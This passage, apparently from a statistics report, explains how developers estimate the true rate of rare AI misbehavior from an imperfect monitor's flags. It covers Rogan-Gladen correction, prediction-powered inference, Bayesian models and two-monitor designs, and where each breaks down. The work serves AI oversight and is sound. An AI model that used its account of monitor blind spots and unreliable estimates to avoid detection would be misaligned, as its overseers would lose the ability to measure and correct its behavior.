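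If Se and Sp are equal, the judge cannot beat plain human grading at any true rate unless both exceed about 85%. Lee and colleagues evaluated seven judges by this standard, using Chatbot Arena votes as the truth, and none beat human grading. Stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini did beat human grading.

The condition is much harder to meet when the misbehavior is rare, because the left side shrinks with θ while the term with f on the right stays constant. For the running example's monitor, the condition holds only above about 210 cases per 100,000, ten times the true rate. So even with 99.9% specificity, the monitor gives a worse estimate here than people counting cases by hand with the same number of labels.

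### What goes wrong when misbehavior is rare

Here is what the correction returns in the running example for different numbers of false alarms among 10,000 labelled clean conversations, with p and Se known exactly:

| False alarms found | Estimated f | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0008 | 45.0 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 20.0 |
| 11 | 0.0011 | 7.5 |
| 12 | 0.0012 | −5.0 |

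Each additional false alarm lowers the corrected rate by 12.5 per 100,000. If the estimate of f exceeds the flag rate of 0.00116, the corrected rate is negative. With 10,000 labels, this would happen by chance about 30% of the time, even if no one made a mistake.

The correction multiplies a relative error in f by f(1 − θ)/(J·θ), which is 6.3 here, so a relative standard error of 5% in f becomes one of 31% in θ. Even getting to 5% takes about 400 false alarms, because the relative standard error of a count of k rare events is about 1/√k. At one false alarm per thousand, that requires 400,000 labelled clean conversations. With that many clean conversations and the same 100 bad ones as before, the Lang-Reiczigel interval is about 5 to 35 per 100,000.

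The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of the true rate. To keep the standard error due to f at a quarter of the true rate, the developer needs about 25,000 labeled clean conversations if misbehavior occurs in 100 per 100,000 conversations, about 630,000 if it occurs in 20 per 100,000, and about 63 million if it occurs in 2 per 100,000.

If people labeled 400,000 random conversations, they would find about 80 bad ones and would not need the correction. The direct count would give an interval of about 16 to 25 per 100,000, less than a third as wide as the corrected estimate's interval.

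To measure the false positive rate f, reviewers only need to read the roughly 464 conversations that the monitor flags out of the 400,000 and count the false alarms, because nearly all random conversations are clean. But that count also gives them the monitor's precision on this traffic, so they can use a simpler correction, flag rate × precision ÷ sensitivity, which doesn't need a separate estimate of f. The Rogan-Gladen correction makes most sense when people can't read the monitored traffic, for example for privacy reasons, and have to measure f on other data.

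Sometimes material is already known to be clean and needs no labelling. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates what share of research papers language models wrote, and takes its detector's false-positive rate, f, from papers written between 2020 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It also assumes that the detector misses nothing, which reduces the correction to (p − f)/(1 − f). If the detector does miss some papers, the estimate is too low. In the running example, the same assumption would give 16 per 100,000 instead of 20. Few kinds of model misbehavior have a date before which they could not have happened, and f may differ between old and new material.

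#### When the raw flag rate is closer

Fiedler cites a 2003 conference paper in which the epidemiologist Matthias Greiner showed that the corrected rate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw rate. Mean squared error is the variance plus the squared bias. The correction removes bias but adds variance, so it increases the error when the raw rate has little bias. In the running example, the raw rate has no bias when the true rate is about 500 per 100,000, because false alarms and missed cases cancel out. Near that rate, the correction can only add variance.

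The correction also does harm when there are too few labels. At a true rate of 20 per 100,000, the raw rate of 116 is too high by 96, and the corrected rate is more accurate, by this measure, once people have labelled about 1,700 clean conversations. Even with 1,700 labels, there is an 18% chance of seeing no false alarms. The correction would then estimate f as zero and return 145 per 100,000, which is further from the truth than the raw rate. Because the raw rate is nearly six times the true rate, a corrected rate can improve on it and still be a poor estimate.

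Pinterest reports the raw rate by default. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the labeller's bias approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. At a tenth, the correction is safe because a 10% error in f moves the result by only about 1%. But the rule sets no upper limit on f. Once f exceeds half of the measured rate, the correction magnifies relative errors in f, and in the running example f is 86% of the measured rate. Dobi and colleagues don't publish Pinterest's absolute rates, so outsiders can't tell how close its categories come to that point.

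Their other precaution, which is easier to copy, is to treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect, because false alarms dominate when violations are rare. They rerun the labeller on the same posts and send the most influential positives to experts before accepting the rise as real.

### The correction on real data

The correction is small when the behavior being measured is not rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of the same scientific papers, and corrected for the errors of the automatic judge used in the comparison. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% (61 of 70 labelled positives) and a specificity of 96.8% (91 of 94 negatives), so a raw rate of 21% becomes 21.2%. The estimate of the false positive rate, f, rests on only three false positives, and f could plausibly be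 anywhere from 1% to 9%. Even so, the corrected rate would stay between about 15% and 23%.

The same judge would be useless for anything rare, because the correction makes any raw rate below 3.2% negative and Kim and colleagues' procedure then sets it to zero. They also had to assume that the error rates measured on 164 labelled pairs held for all 65,704 pairs the judge compared.

The correction can be imprecise even at a rate of 5%. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests (5.3%) were positive. A separate validation study had found one false positive among 32 women without HIV. The corrected prevalence is 2.4% with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both an infection rate of zero and one of 9%. About 80% of the variance comes from estimating the false positive rate on only 32 women.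 The corrected prevalence would have been 5.7% if none of them had tested positive, and below zero if two had.

The correction produced negative rates in Ravikumar (2026), *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* He had four language models recommend films, toys and local businesses, and measured how often the recommended title was missing from the catalog. Another language model looked for matches, and he checked its judgments against 201 human ones. For toys, where 49% to 61% of recommendations were missing, the correction widened the range to 44% to 65% but did not change the overall finding. For films, the raw rates were only 0.6% to 2.7%, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as his main result.

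He attributes the failure to having only three missing films among his labels. His published error figures suggest a different cause. They imply that the judge made one mistake on 43 labelled films, calling a film missing when the catalog had it. One mistake in the 40 films that were in the catalog is a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Three of the four raw rates (0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%) are lower than that, so the correction turned them negative.

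The correction fails when a monitor never flags anything. In *Catching One in Five*, the automatic gate on a food-ordering agent flagged none of 100 test conversations, though people confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The flagged rate p is then 0, so the formula returns −f/(Se − f), which is zero or less for any monitor better than chance.

More labels wouldn't have helped, because the gate reacted only to crashes and a few hard-coded checks. Its developers had never connected it to the language-model judge that scored the conversations. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge recorded a suspected bug in 125, and the gate passed them all. The gate's sensitivity and false-positive rate for quality problems were therefore both about zero, so the correction amounts to dividing zero by zero.

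The same paper also applies the correction to a hypothetical gate that flags 10% of conversations. With a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100%, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. This range is only illustrative, because nobody had measured the specificity, and the sensitivity was based on recurring types of defect while the flag rate is based on conversations.

### Negative rates and zeros

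A true rate can't be negative, so researchers usually report a negative estimate as zero. According to Flor and colleagues, this isn't necessary when f is below Se and the flag rate lies between the two. About 4% of their simulated surveys gave an impossible estimate, although that figure depends on their settings.

Whether to replace a negative estimate with zero depends on how negative it is relative to its standard error. An estimate of −5 per 100,000 with a standard error of 40 could easily arise by chance. An estimate of −50 with a standard error of 8 means that f was almost certainly measured on material unlike the monitored traffic, and Flor and colleagues advise against correcting until the cause is found. They mention an Australian survey of *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, that published only uncorrected figures. Correcting for the test's known error rates would have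 made the prevalence negative in two age groups.

Replacing negative estimates with zero also introduces a bias. If the developer in the running example measured f anew every month with 10,000 labels and reported zero whenever the correction gave a negative number, the long-run average would be about 28 per 100,000 instead of 20. This happens because the negative estimates are raised to zero while the estimates that are too high stay unchanged. A reader who sees a zero may also conclude that the misbehavior did not occur. It is safer to keep the negative estimates for averaging and to publish the interval, whose upper end is still informative.

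### Reporting a range instead of a number

When Se and f are too uncertain for a single estimate, a developer can report every true rate that is consistent with what it knows about them. This takes two applications of the same formula. As long as f < p < Se, the corrected rate falls when either Se or f rises, so the extremes are

lowest θ = (p − f_max)/(Se_max − f_max)

highest θ = (p − f_min)/(Se_min − f_min)

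If the developer is confident that Se is between 0.6 and 0.9 and that f is between 80 and 110 per 100,000, the true rate is between 7 and 60 per 100,000. This range is wide, but it doesn't assume a normal distribution or require large samples. It ignores chance variation in the flag rate, which is small with a million conversations. A Bayesian model also estimates which values within the range are more probable.

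Edwards and colleagues point out that some combinations of Se and Sp could not have produced the observed flag rate at any true prevalence, and that a sensitivity analysis should exclude them. With a flag rate of 30%, for example, a test with a specificity above 70% must have a sensitivity of at least 30%. For a monitor of rare misbehavior, the useful constraint is that the false positive rate f can't exceed the flag rate p, apart from chance. The same constraint limits f for OpenAI's graders. In the running example, ten false alarms in 10,000 labels put f at roughly 50–180 per 100,000, and the constraint narrows that range to 50–116. If Se is between 0.6 and 0.9, the true rate is then between 0 and 110 per 100,000.

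An upper limit is available even to a developer that has never labelled a clean conversation. Setting f to zero gives the largest possible value, so

θ ≤ p/Se_min

In the running example, the limit is 193 per 100,000 if the monitor's sensitivity is at least 0.6, but it rises to 1,160 per 100,000 if sensitivity could be as low as 0.1. The limit therefore depends heavily on the lower bound for sensitivity, which can be estimated only from known bad cases.

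## Can a labelled random sample correct the rate directly?

If people label a random sample of the conversations that the monitor has already checked, a developer can correct the flag rate without estimating sensitivity or the false-positive rate. Several formulas do this, and for common behavior they are more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction, often much more so. At 20 cases per 100,000 conversations, though, the best of them is barely more precise than ignoring the monitor and counting the bad conversations in the sample.

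### Double sampling

The statistician Aaron Tenenbein described an early version, double sampling, in 1970. A cheap, error-prone device classifies every unit, and an expensive, accurate one classifies a random subsample. With a monitor as the cheap device and people as the expensive one, the estimate is

θ = p·a + (1 − p)·b

In the labelled sample, a is the share of flagged conversations that are bad (the monitor's precision), and b is the share of passed conversations that are bad. The flag rate p is measured over all traffic. In the running example, a is 13.8% and b is 4 per 100,000, so flagged conversations contribute 16 per 100,000 to the true rate and passed ones contribute 4.

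The first term is flag rate times precision, as in the earlier, simpler correction. The formula accounts for missed cases through b, so it doesn't need to divide by sensitivity.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the flag rate and subtracts the monitor's average error. With m random labels, the estimate is

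θ = p − (false alarms − missed cases)/m

where both counts come from the labelled sample. As Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, point out, survey statisticians already had this formula under the name "difference estimator".

The tuned version, PPI++, starts from the labels instead:

θ = y + λ·(p − q)

In this formula, y is the share of labelled conversations that are bad, and q is the share of labelled conversations that the monitor flagged. If the monitor flagged a smaller share of the labelled sample than of all traffic, the sample probably also has too small a share of bad conversations, so the formula raises the estimate. The weight λ sets the size of the adjustment. Setting λ to 0 leaves the monitor out, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for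 any fixed λ, even if the monitor is biased.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the weight that makes the variance smallest. If n conversations have a verdict but no label, it is

λ = (a − b)·n/(n + m)

With plenty of traffic, the last factor is close to 1. For rare misbehavior, b is tiny, so the best weight is almost exactly the monitor's precision.

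They also derive an efficient estimator, meaning one with the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. It replaces each verdict with μ, the share of labelled conversations with that verdict that are bad:

θ = average of μ over all conversations + average of (label − μ) over the labelled ones

For yes/no verdicts, μ equals a if the verdict is a flag and b if it is a pass. The second term is then exactly zero, because a and b are averages of the labels. This leaves p·a + (1 − p)·b, which is Tenenbein's formula from 1970.

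PPI++ with the best weight matches the efficient estimator in large samples, again because the monitor gives only two verdicts. A straight line can pass through any two points, and λ is the slope of the line from b to a. If a monitor gives a suspicion score instead, the relation between score and truth may be curved. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a three-level score, PPI++ intervals remained valid, but estimators that allowed for a curve gave shorter intervals.

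### The comparison with Rogan-Gladen

Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller large-sample variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction for every imperfect monitor that does better than chance. The reason is easiest to see when the monitor has read unlimited traffic and all the uncertainty comes from the m labels. Write w for the random variation in the monitor's verdicts once the truth is given:

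w = (1 − θ)·f(1 − f) + θ·Se(1 − Se)

The two variances are then

Var(Rogan-Gladen) = w/(m·J²)

Var(PPI) = [ w + (1 − J)²·θ(1 − θ) ]/m

The Rogan-Gladen correction divides w by J², which increases it. PPI instead adds a term that is always smaller than that increase, and the difference is greatest for weak monitors.

Their simulations used 2,000 items, with human labels for 20, 100 or 200 of them. The judges' sensitivity and specificity were between 60% and 80%. The intervals for all the corrected estimates contained the true rate about as often as they should, or more often. PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave the shortest intervals, typically 35–55% narrower than PPI's. With sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. The lowest true rate in these simulations was 10%, which is 500 times the rate in the running example.

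Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, with a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27–30 percentage points wide for PPI++ and the efficient estimator, 35–44 for PPI and 76–96 for Rogan-Gladen. They don't give the interval from the labelled votes alone, but the usual formula gives a width of 23–26 points for 41 to 49 votes split about evenly, so the judges do not appear to have narrowed the interval. The judges were weak, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46.

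*Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job site Indeed, reports a similar result. A language model classified about 4,000 records, and people checked about 100 of them. The Rogan-Gladen correction gave an estimate of 66.6%, with an interval from 47.9% to 85.3%, or about ±19 percentage points. If the 100 records were a random sample, the human labels alone would have given about ±9 points, and PPI++ about ±8.

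### Two thousand labels in the running example

Suppose people label 2,000 random conversations and the monitor has read so many that the flag rate is known exactly. These are the standard errors from the large-sample formulas, per 100,000, for the running example's monitor at different true rates:

| True rate per 100,000 | Labels alone | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 671 | 364 | 320 | 320 |
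| 1,000 | 222 | 142 | 122 | 120 |
| 100 | 71 | 95 | 77 | 57 |
| 20 | 32 | 90 | 72 | 30 |

PPI beats Rogan-Gladen in every row, as the proof implies. In the bottom two rows, both do worse than an estimate that ignores the monitor's verdicts.

PPI does badly there because it has to estimate the monitor's average error. The monitor is wrong about 104 conversations per 100,000 (100 false alarms and 4 missed cases), while only 20 per 100,000 are bad. Errors are about five times as common as bad conversations, so their count in the labelled sample varies more than the count of bad conversations does.

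According to Song and colleagues' general condition, when labels are scarce relative to traffic, PPI has a lower variance than labels alone only if the variance of the verdicts is less than twice their covariance with the labels. For rare misbehavior, this means that more than half the flags must be correct. The running example's monitor meets this condition only when the true rate is above about 125 per 100,000.

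PPI++ avoids the damage by giving the monitor little weight (the best λ is 0.138), and the variance falls by 11% compared with using labels alone. Labelling about 250 more conversations would give the same improvement. The proportional reduction in variance is the squared correlation between verdict and label, which for rare misbehavior is close to sensitivity times precision (here 0.80 × 0.138). A developer with rough estimates of both can therefore roughly predict the gain from PPI++ before labelling a random sample.

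Even the standard error of 30 overstates how much a developer can learn from a sample this small. A sample of 2,000 contains 0.4 bad conversations on average, and 67% of the time it contains none. Labels alone, double sampling and PPI++ would then all return a rate of zero with an estimated standard error of zero. Rogan-Gladen would give no estimate, because it needs bad conversations to measure sensitivity. PPI would return 116 per 100,000 if the sample also contained no false alarms, 66 if it contained one, 16 if it contained two and −34 if it contained three. Across all samples, PPI's estimate is negative nearly a third of the time.

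Song and colleagues cite a rule that, in small samples, PPI++ beats labels alone when the correlation between verdict and label exceeds 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of labels. The correlation here is 0.33, so twelve labels would be enough. But the rule assumes normally distributed data, and twelve labelled conversations would almost never include a bad one.

The usual interval works only if the sample contains enough bad conversations. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) provides one data point on how many are needed, using credit card fraud. Its test set had 142,404 transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. With 2.5% of the transactions labelled, a random sample contained 5.6 frauds on average, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.1% of the time, both for PPI and for labels alone. Using a model to choose which transactions to label lowered this coverage to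 between 63% and 82%. In the running example, people would have to label 28,000 conversations to expect 5.6 bad ones.

A precise estimate requires more labels. To get a standard error of 5 per 100,000, a quarter of the true rate, a developer would need about 80,000 labels without the monitor, 71,000 with PPI++ and 416,000 with PPI.

Only about two of 2,000 random labels fall on flagged conversations, so the sample gives almost no information about precision. This accounts for 78% of the variance of the double-sampling estimate. Labelling a larger share of the flagged conversations, with weights to compensate, would reduce that variance. In *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025) use a text classifier with several such survey designs to estimate the number of hate crimes in Swedish police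 reports. They conclude that this approach can save much of the reading if labelled training data already exist.

### Random labels, used once

These estimators don't require an accurate monitor, but they do require the labelled conversations to be chosen at random. If people label the ones that users complained about, for example, the sample will contain too many bad conversations, and every formula above will give a biased estimate, including the plain count.

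The labels must also play no part in building the monitor. Developers often read the monitor's mistakes and rewrite its instructions to fix them. If they then measure its errors on the same conversations, the monitor will look more accurate than it is. Song and colleagues call this "double-dipping" and show on housing data that it makes intervals too narrow. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulates fitting a prediction rule and correcting it with the same labels. When a tenth of the 500 data points had labels, intervals meant to contain the truth 95% of the time did so about 58% of the time. Using separate data for fitting and correction brought that figure almost back to 95%. For a monitor, the simplest safeguard is to set aside a random sample that nobody looks at until the instructions are final.

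### Old labels

Labelling tens of thousands of conversations for every report is expensive, so developers will want to reuse last month's labels, but whether they can do so depends on what has changed since then.

The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid as long as Se and f, the chances of a flag given the true label, stay constant. Double sampling with old labels instead requires a constant chance of misbehavior given a flag (or a pass), and PPI with old labels requires a constant average error, p − θ. Under label shift, where the true rate changes and the monitor does not, precision changes too, because a = Se·θ/p. Rogan-Gladen then remains valid, but the other estimates are pulled toward the old rate.

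In the label-shift simulation by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, the judge had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. When the rate is 25% in the labelled sample but 50% in the test data, the formulas give 25% for labels alone, 32% for double sampling, 40% for PPI and 50% for Rogan-Gladen. In general, PPI's bias is (1 − J) times the difference between the labelled-sample and test rates, so it is small for a good monitor.

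Fiedler objects that the judge's error rates change, particularly when it grades a different model. He simulated two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 percentage points, and used the judge's error rates on the first to correct the results for both. The judge had a J of 0.3 on the first model. When its J on the second was 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the difference in accuracy was further from the truth than the uncorrected estimate, and its intervals missed the true difference more often. PPI++ remained comparatively stable, but it used labels from both models. Using labels from both for Rogan-Gladen removed much of its bias, although its estimates still varied more than those from PPI++.

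The two results are compatible, since Lee and colleagues changed the true rate and kept the judge fixed, while Fiedler changed how the judge erred. In the running example, suppose a developer labelled enough conversations last month to know every quantity exactly, and applies those numbers to this month's flag rate:

| Change since labelling | Flag rate | True rate | Rogan-Gladen | PPI | PPI++ or double sampling |
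|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior doubles | 132 | 40 | 40 | 36 | 22 |
| False-positive rate rises by a fifth | 136 | 20 | 45 | 40 | 23 |

Double sampling and PPI++ have the lowest variance, but with old labels their estimates would barely rise if misbehavior doubled, because they give flags so little weight that they mostly repeat last month's rate. The Rogan-Gladen estimate would show the doubling, but it would also show one that never happened if the monitor started raising a few more false alarms. The flag rates, 132 and 136 per 100,000, are too similar to distinguish the two changes.

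Lee and colleagues defend their assumption by arguing that evaluators normally keep the same judge and instructions. But a new model may write longer responses or use a different style, which can change the judge's errors, and the true rate may well change at the same time. Chen and colleagues leave both kinds of change to future work.

Double sampling, PPI and PPI++ are valid whichever change has occurred, provided they use a new random sample from the current traffic. Reusing old error rates takes fewer labels, but Fiedler points out that checking whether the rates have stayed the same requires labelling some of each model's outputs, which reduces the saving. The check can also be inconclusive. On mathematics questions, one of his judges had a J of 0.40 on one model's answers and 0.52 on another's, with a 95% interval for the difference of −0.25 to 0.02. The interval includes both zero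 and differences large enough to make the reused correction badly wrong.

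## What do Bayesian models add when no label is fully trusted?

A Bayesian model treats the true rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate as unknowns, and is used to find which combinations of them could have produced the counts. Its estimates never fall below zero, and a developer can add what it knows from earlier tests. Some versions need no reference labels, only two or more monitors that make errors independently. Language models mostly don't make errors independently, and when misbehavior is rare, even a slight overlap between two monitors' false alarms can nearly double the estimate.

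### One monitor with validation counts

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the unknowns before seeing the data. The data turn the prior into a posterior, which describes what is reasonable to believe afterwards. For a monitor with a validation sample, the model needs one line for each count:

- number of flags ~ Binomial(n, f + (Se − f)·θ)
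- false alarms among m₀ labelled clean conversations ~ Binomial(m₀, f)
- catches among m₁ labelled bad conversations ~ Binomial(m₁, Se)

Binomial(n, q) is the distribution of the number of successes in n independent trials that each succeed with probability q. The unknowns θ, Se and f usually get beta priors, which cover the range from 0 to 1. Beta(1, 1) is flat, and Beta(a, b) has the same effect as starting with a flat prior and then seeing a − 1 positives and b − 1 negatives. The posterior probability of any combination of θ, Se and f is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the three counts given that combination.

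*Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) fits this model to disease test data using Stan, a program that draws thousands of combinations of parameter values in proportion to their posterior probability. The spread of θ across the draws shows how uncertain the true rate is.

In the running example, the monitor raised 10 false alarms in 10,000 clean conversations and caught 80 of 100 bad ones. With flat priors, the posterior median rate is about 32 per 100,000, and the shortest interval that holds 95% of the probability runs from 0 to about 75. The Lang-Reiczigel interval for the same data ran from 0 to 90.

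If people had found 12 false alarms instead of 10, the Rogan-Gladen correction would have returned −5 per 100,000. The Bayesian median would be about 23 per 100,000, with an interval from 0 to about 63. A false-positive rate well above the flag rate could not have produced so few flags, so the model gives such rates almost no probability. But because the estimate is always positive, it tends to be too high when the data are weak. A developer that averaged these medians over many months would overstate the true rate, and should fit all the months in one model instead.

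The flat prior on θ is also less neutral than it looks, because before any data it gives a 99.9% chance that more than one conversation in a thousand contains the misbehavior. If the developer instead uses Beta(1, 4999), which has a mean of 20 per 100,000, then with 10 false alarms in 10,000 labelled clean conversations the median falls from 32 to about 13 per 100,000, and the upper end of the interval falls from 75 to about 47. With 400,000 labelled clean conversations, the median would be about 20 under the flat prior and 17 under Beta(1, 4999). The prior matters this much with 10,000 labels because they leave f so uncertain.

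In simulations by Flor and colleagues, the Bayesian interval was only about as reliable as the Lang-Reiczigel interval. The better reason to choose a Bayesian model is therefore that it is easy to extend, for instance to error rates that differ between validation studies.

### The Santa Clara survey

That extension became important in a dispute about the coronavirus. In April 2020, Eran Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford University tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. After weighting the sample to resemble the county's population, they reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had already had the virus, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people who caught it, compared with estimates of 0.5% to 1% from other outbreaks.

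The antibody test had given 2 false positives in 401 samples known to be negative, or 0.5%. But a test with a false-positive rate of 1.5% would give two or fewer about 6% of the time, and at that rate false positives alone would account for all 50 positive results. Gelman and Carpenter fitted the model above with flat priors and got an interval for prevalence from 0 to 1.8%. Gelman and Vehtari (2022) later ran the same model in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing* and got 0.09% to 1.84%.

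Bendavid's team then published a second version with much more validation data, from 13 studies of specificity and three of sensitivity. Together, the specificity studies found 16 false positives in 3,324 samples, but their results disagree. Gelman's *Simple Bayesian analysis inference of coronavirus infection rate from the Stanford study* (2020) lists the counts, including no false positives in 1,102 samples in one study and 4 in 150 in another. The statistician William Fithian showed that a constant specificity could not plausibly produce such differences.

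Gelman and Carpenter therefore used a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own sensitivity and specificity, drawn from a common distribution. The model estimates how much the studies vary and allows the Santa Clara test to differ from all of them. The results depend heavily on the prior for that variation:

| Analysis of the 50 positive tests | 95% interval for the infection rate |
|---|---|
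| First report, weighted to the county | 2.5–4.2% |
| First report's validation data, flat priors | 0–1.8% |
| Second report's validation data, added together | 0.7–1.9% |
| Hierarchical model, weak priors on variation | 0–16% |
| Hierarchical model, stronger priors on variation | 0.1–2.1% |

An infection rate of 16% looks absurd when 1.5% of tests were positive, because the test would have to miss more than 90% of infections. But three sensitivity studies are too few to rule out that much variation in sensitivity between laboratories. The stronger prior assumes that if the typical sensitivity is 83%, most laboratories will fall between about 78% and 87%. Gelman and Carpenter argue that this dependence on assumptions is unavoidable, since even adding the studies together assumes that the variation is zero.

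A developer that has tested its monitor's sensitivity on three collections of bad conversations is in the same position. Gelman and Vehtari use a diagnostic that could help. It gives the prior or the data slightly more or less weight and measures how far the posterior moves. In the hierarchical model with weak priors, the estimated infection rate responded more than eight times as strongly to the prior as to the survey's test counts.

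Other analyses of the survey also did not rule out a rate near zero. *Bayesian Beta-Binomial Prevalence Estimation Using an Imperfect Test* (2020) gives an interval of 0.09% to 3.51%. *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020) uses a method without priors and finds that the narrower published ranges are justified only if the false-positive rate was near 0.5%. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that Bendavid's team kept a higher estimate after weighting, 2.8% with an interval of 1.3% to 4.7%.

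More elaborate models can introduce new errors. In *When Bayes goes bad*, Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) studied a survey of 4,799 blood donors in Melbourne, where 77 tests were positive. The estimated infection rate kept falling as they adjusted for more characteristics, such as postcode and age. Adjusting for an unrepresentative sample can legitimately change an estimate, so they also used the model to predict the share of positives in the sample itself. That prediction fell too, which pointed to a fault in the model. They traced it to weak priors on the adjustment terms. As they added terms, these priors changed the estimated specificity, which increased the share of positives attributed to test error. A developer that breaks down a rare misbehavior by language, product and country could have the same problem, and the same check would reveal it.

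### When the reference labels are wrong

All of these models assume that someone knows the true status of the validation samples. For a monitor, this is usually a reviewer. Suppose reviewers recognize 90% of bad conversations and mislabel one in 10,000 clean conversations as bad. In a million conversations, of which 200 are bad, they would label 280 as bad, 180 correctly and 100 wrongly.

If the monitor makes its mistakes independently of the reviewers, it flags 144 of the 180 and almost none of the 100. Its sensitivity would therefore appear to be 144/280, or 51%, when it is really 80%. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, give the general formula. In this report's notation, with f_ref for the reviewers' false-positive rate and r for the share of conversations they call bad, the error is

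measured Se − true Se = −(1 − θ)·f_ref·J/r

For common behavior, r is large and the error is small. Here r is only 28 per 100,000, so a reviewer error rate of one in 10,000 lowers the measured sensitivity by 29 percentage points. The measured false-positive rate rises only from 100 to about 102 per 100,000. Putting both measured rates into the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimated true rate of 28 per 100,000, which is the rate at which reviewers call conversations bad.

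The bias can also go the other way. If the monitor flags the same 100 clean conversations that the reviewers mislabel, its sensitivity appears to be 244/280, or 87%. Subtil and colleagues add a covariance term to the formula for this case.

A common remedy is to send only the disagreements between monitor and reviewer to an expert. Medical statisticians call this discrepant analysis and have mostly condemned it, and the US Food and Drug Administration considers it inappropriate for estimating sensitivity and specificity. Whether it works here depends on whether the monitor and reviewers make the same errors. With independent errors and a perfect expert, it would find 196 of the 200 bad conversations and add almost no false ones. If the monitor and reviewers share the 100 false alarms, the expert never sees them, and the count comes to 296. Subtil and colleagues were surprised to find that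 in some scenarios discrepant analysis was the best of the methods they compared.

### Two monitors and no reference labels

In 1980, the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate error rates when no test is a trusted reference. Their model compares the verdicts of two imperfect tests in two populations. Each conversation falls into one of four cells, depending on which monitors flag it. If the monitors err independently once the truth is given, the share that both of them flag is

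θ·Se₁·Se₂ + (1 − θ)·f₁·f₂

and the other three cells have similar formulas. The four shares add up to one, so each population supplies three independent numbers. Whether they are enough depends on the number of unknowns:

| Design | Unknowns | Independent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Two monitors, one population | 5 (one θ, two Se, two f) | 3 |
| Two monitors, two populations | 6 (two θ, two Se, two f) | 6 |
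| Three monitors, one population | 7 (one θ, three Se, three f) | 7 |

With five unknowns and three numbers, many true rates fit the data equally well, so the choice among them depends on the priors. Evans (2022), in *Confusion Matrices and Accuracy Statistics for Binary Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, recommends this design only when most of the priors are informative, for instance because one classifier's error rates are already known. In his example, two classifiers judge 150 items, and the estimated prevalence is 29.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. Even perfect labels on 150 items would leave a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so the reported uncertainty must be too small.

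A second population supplies the missing numbers, provided that its true rate is different. Suppose a developer runs two monitors, both like the one in the running example, on a million ordinary conversations and on a million from a riskier product where the true rate is 200 per 100,000. These are the expected counts:

| | Ordinary traffic | Riskier product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by each monitor | 1,160 | 2,598 | 1,438 |
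| Flagged by both | 129 | 1,281 | 1,152 |

The extra flags in the riskier product come almost entirely from extra misbehavior. One monitor flags 1,152 of the 1,438 extra conversations that the other flags, so its sensitivity is about 80%. Independent false alarms coincide only about once in a million conversations, which leaves 128 bad conversations in ordinary traffic that both monitors flagged. Two monitors that each catch 80% of bad conversations independently will both catch 64% of them, so the developer can estimate a total of 128/0.64, or 200, without reading any conversations.

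This calculation assumes that each monitor has the same error rates in both populations. If the false-positive rate is a fifth higher in the riskier product, each monitor's extra flags rise to 1,638, the estimated sensitivity falls to 70%, and the estimated rate in ordinary traffic rises from 20 to 26 per 100,000. Populations with very different true rates tend to differ in other ways too, so a suitable pair is hard to find.

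Assuming independent errors causes more trouble. Suppose a tenth of the two monitors' false alarms fall on the same conversations, because both flag the same kind of crime fiction. The monitors then share about 100 false flags in each population. The difference between populations barely changes, so the model still estimates sensitivity at 80%. But it treats about 228 joint flags in ordinary traffic as real cases, and so estimates 228/0.64 = 356 bad conversations, or 36 per 100,000. It also underestimates the false-positive rate, at 88 per 100,000 instead of 100.

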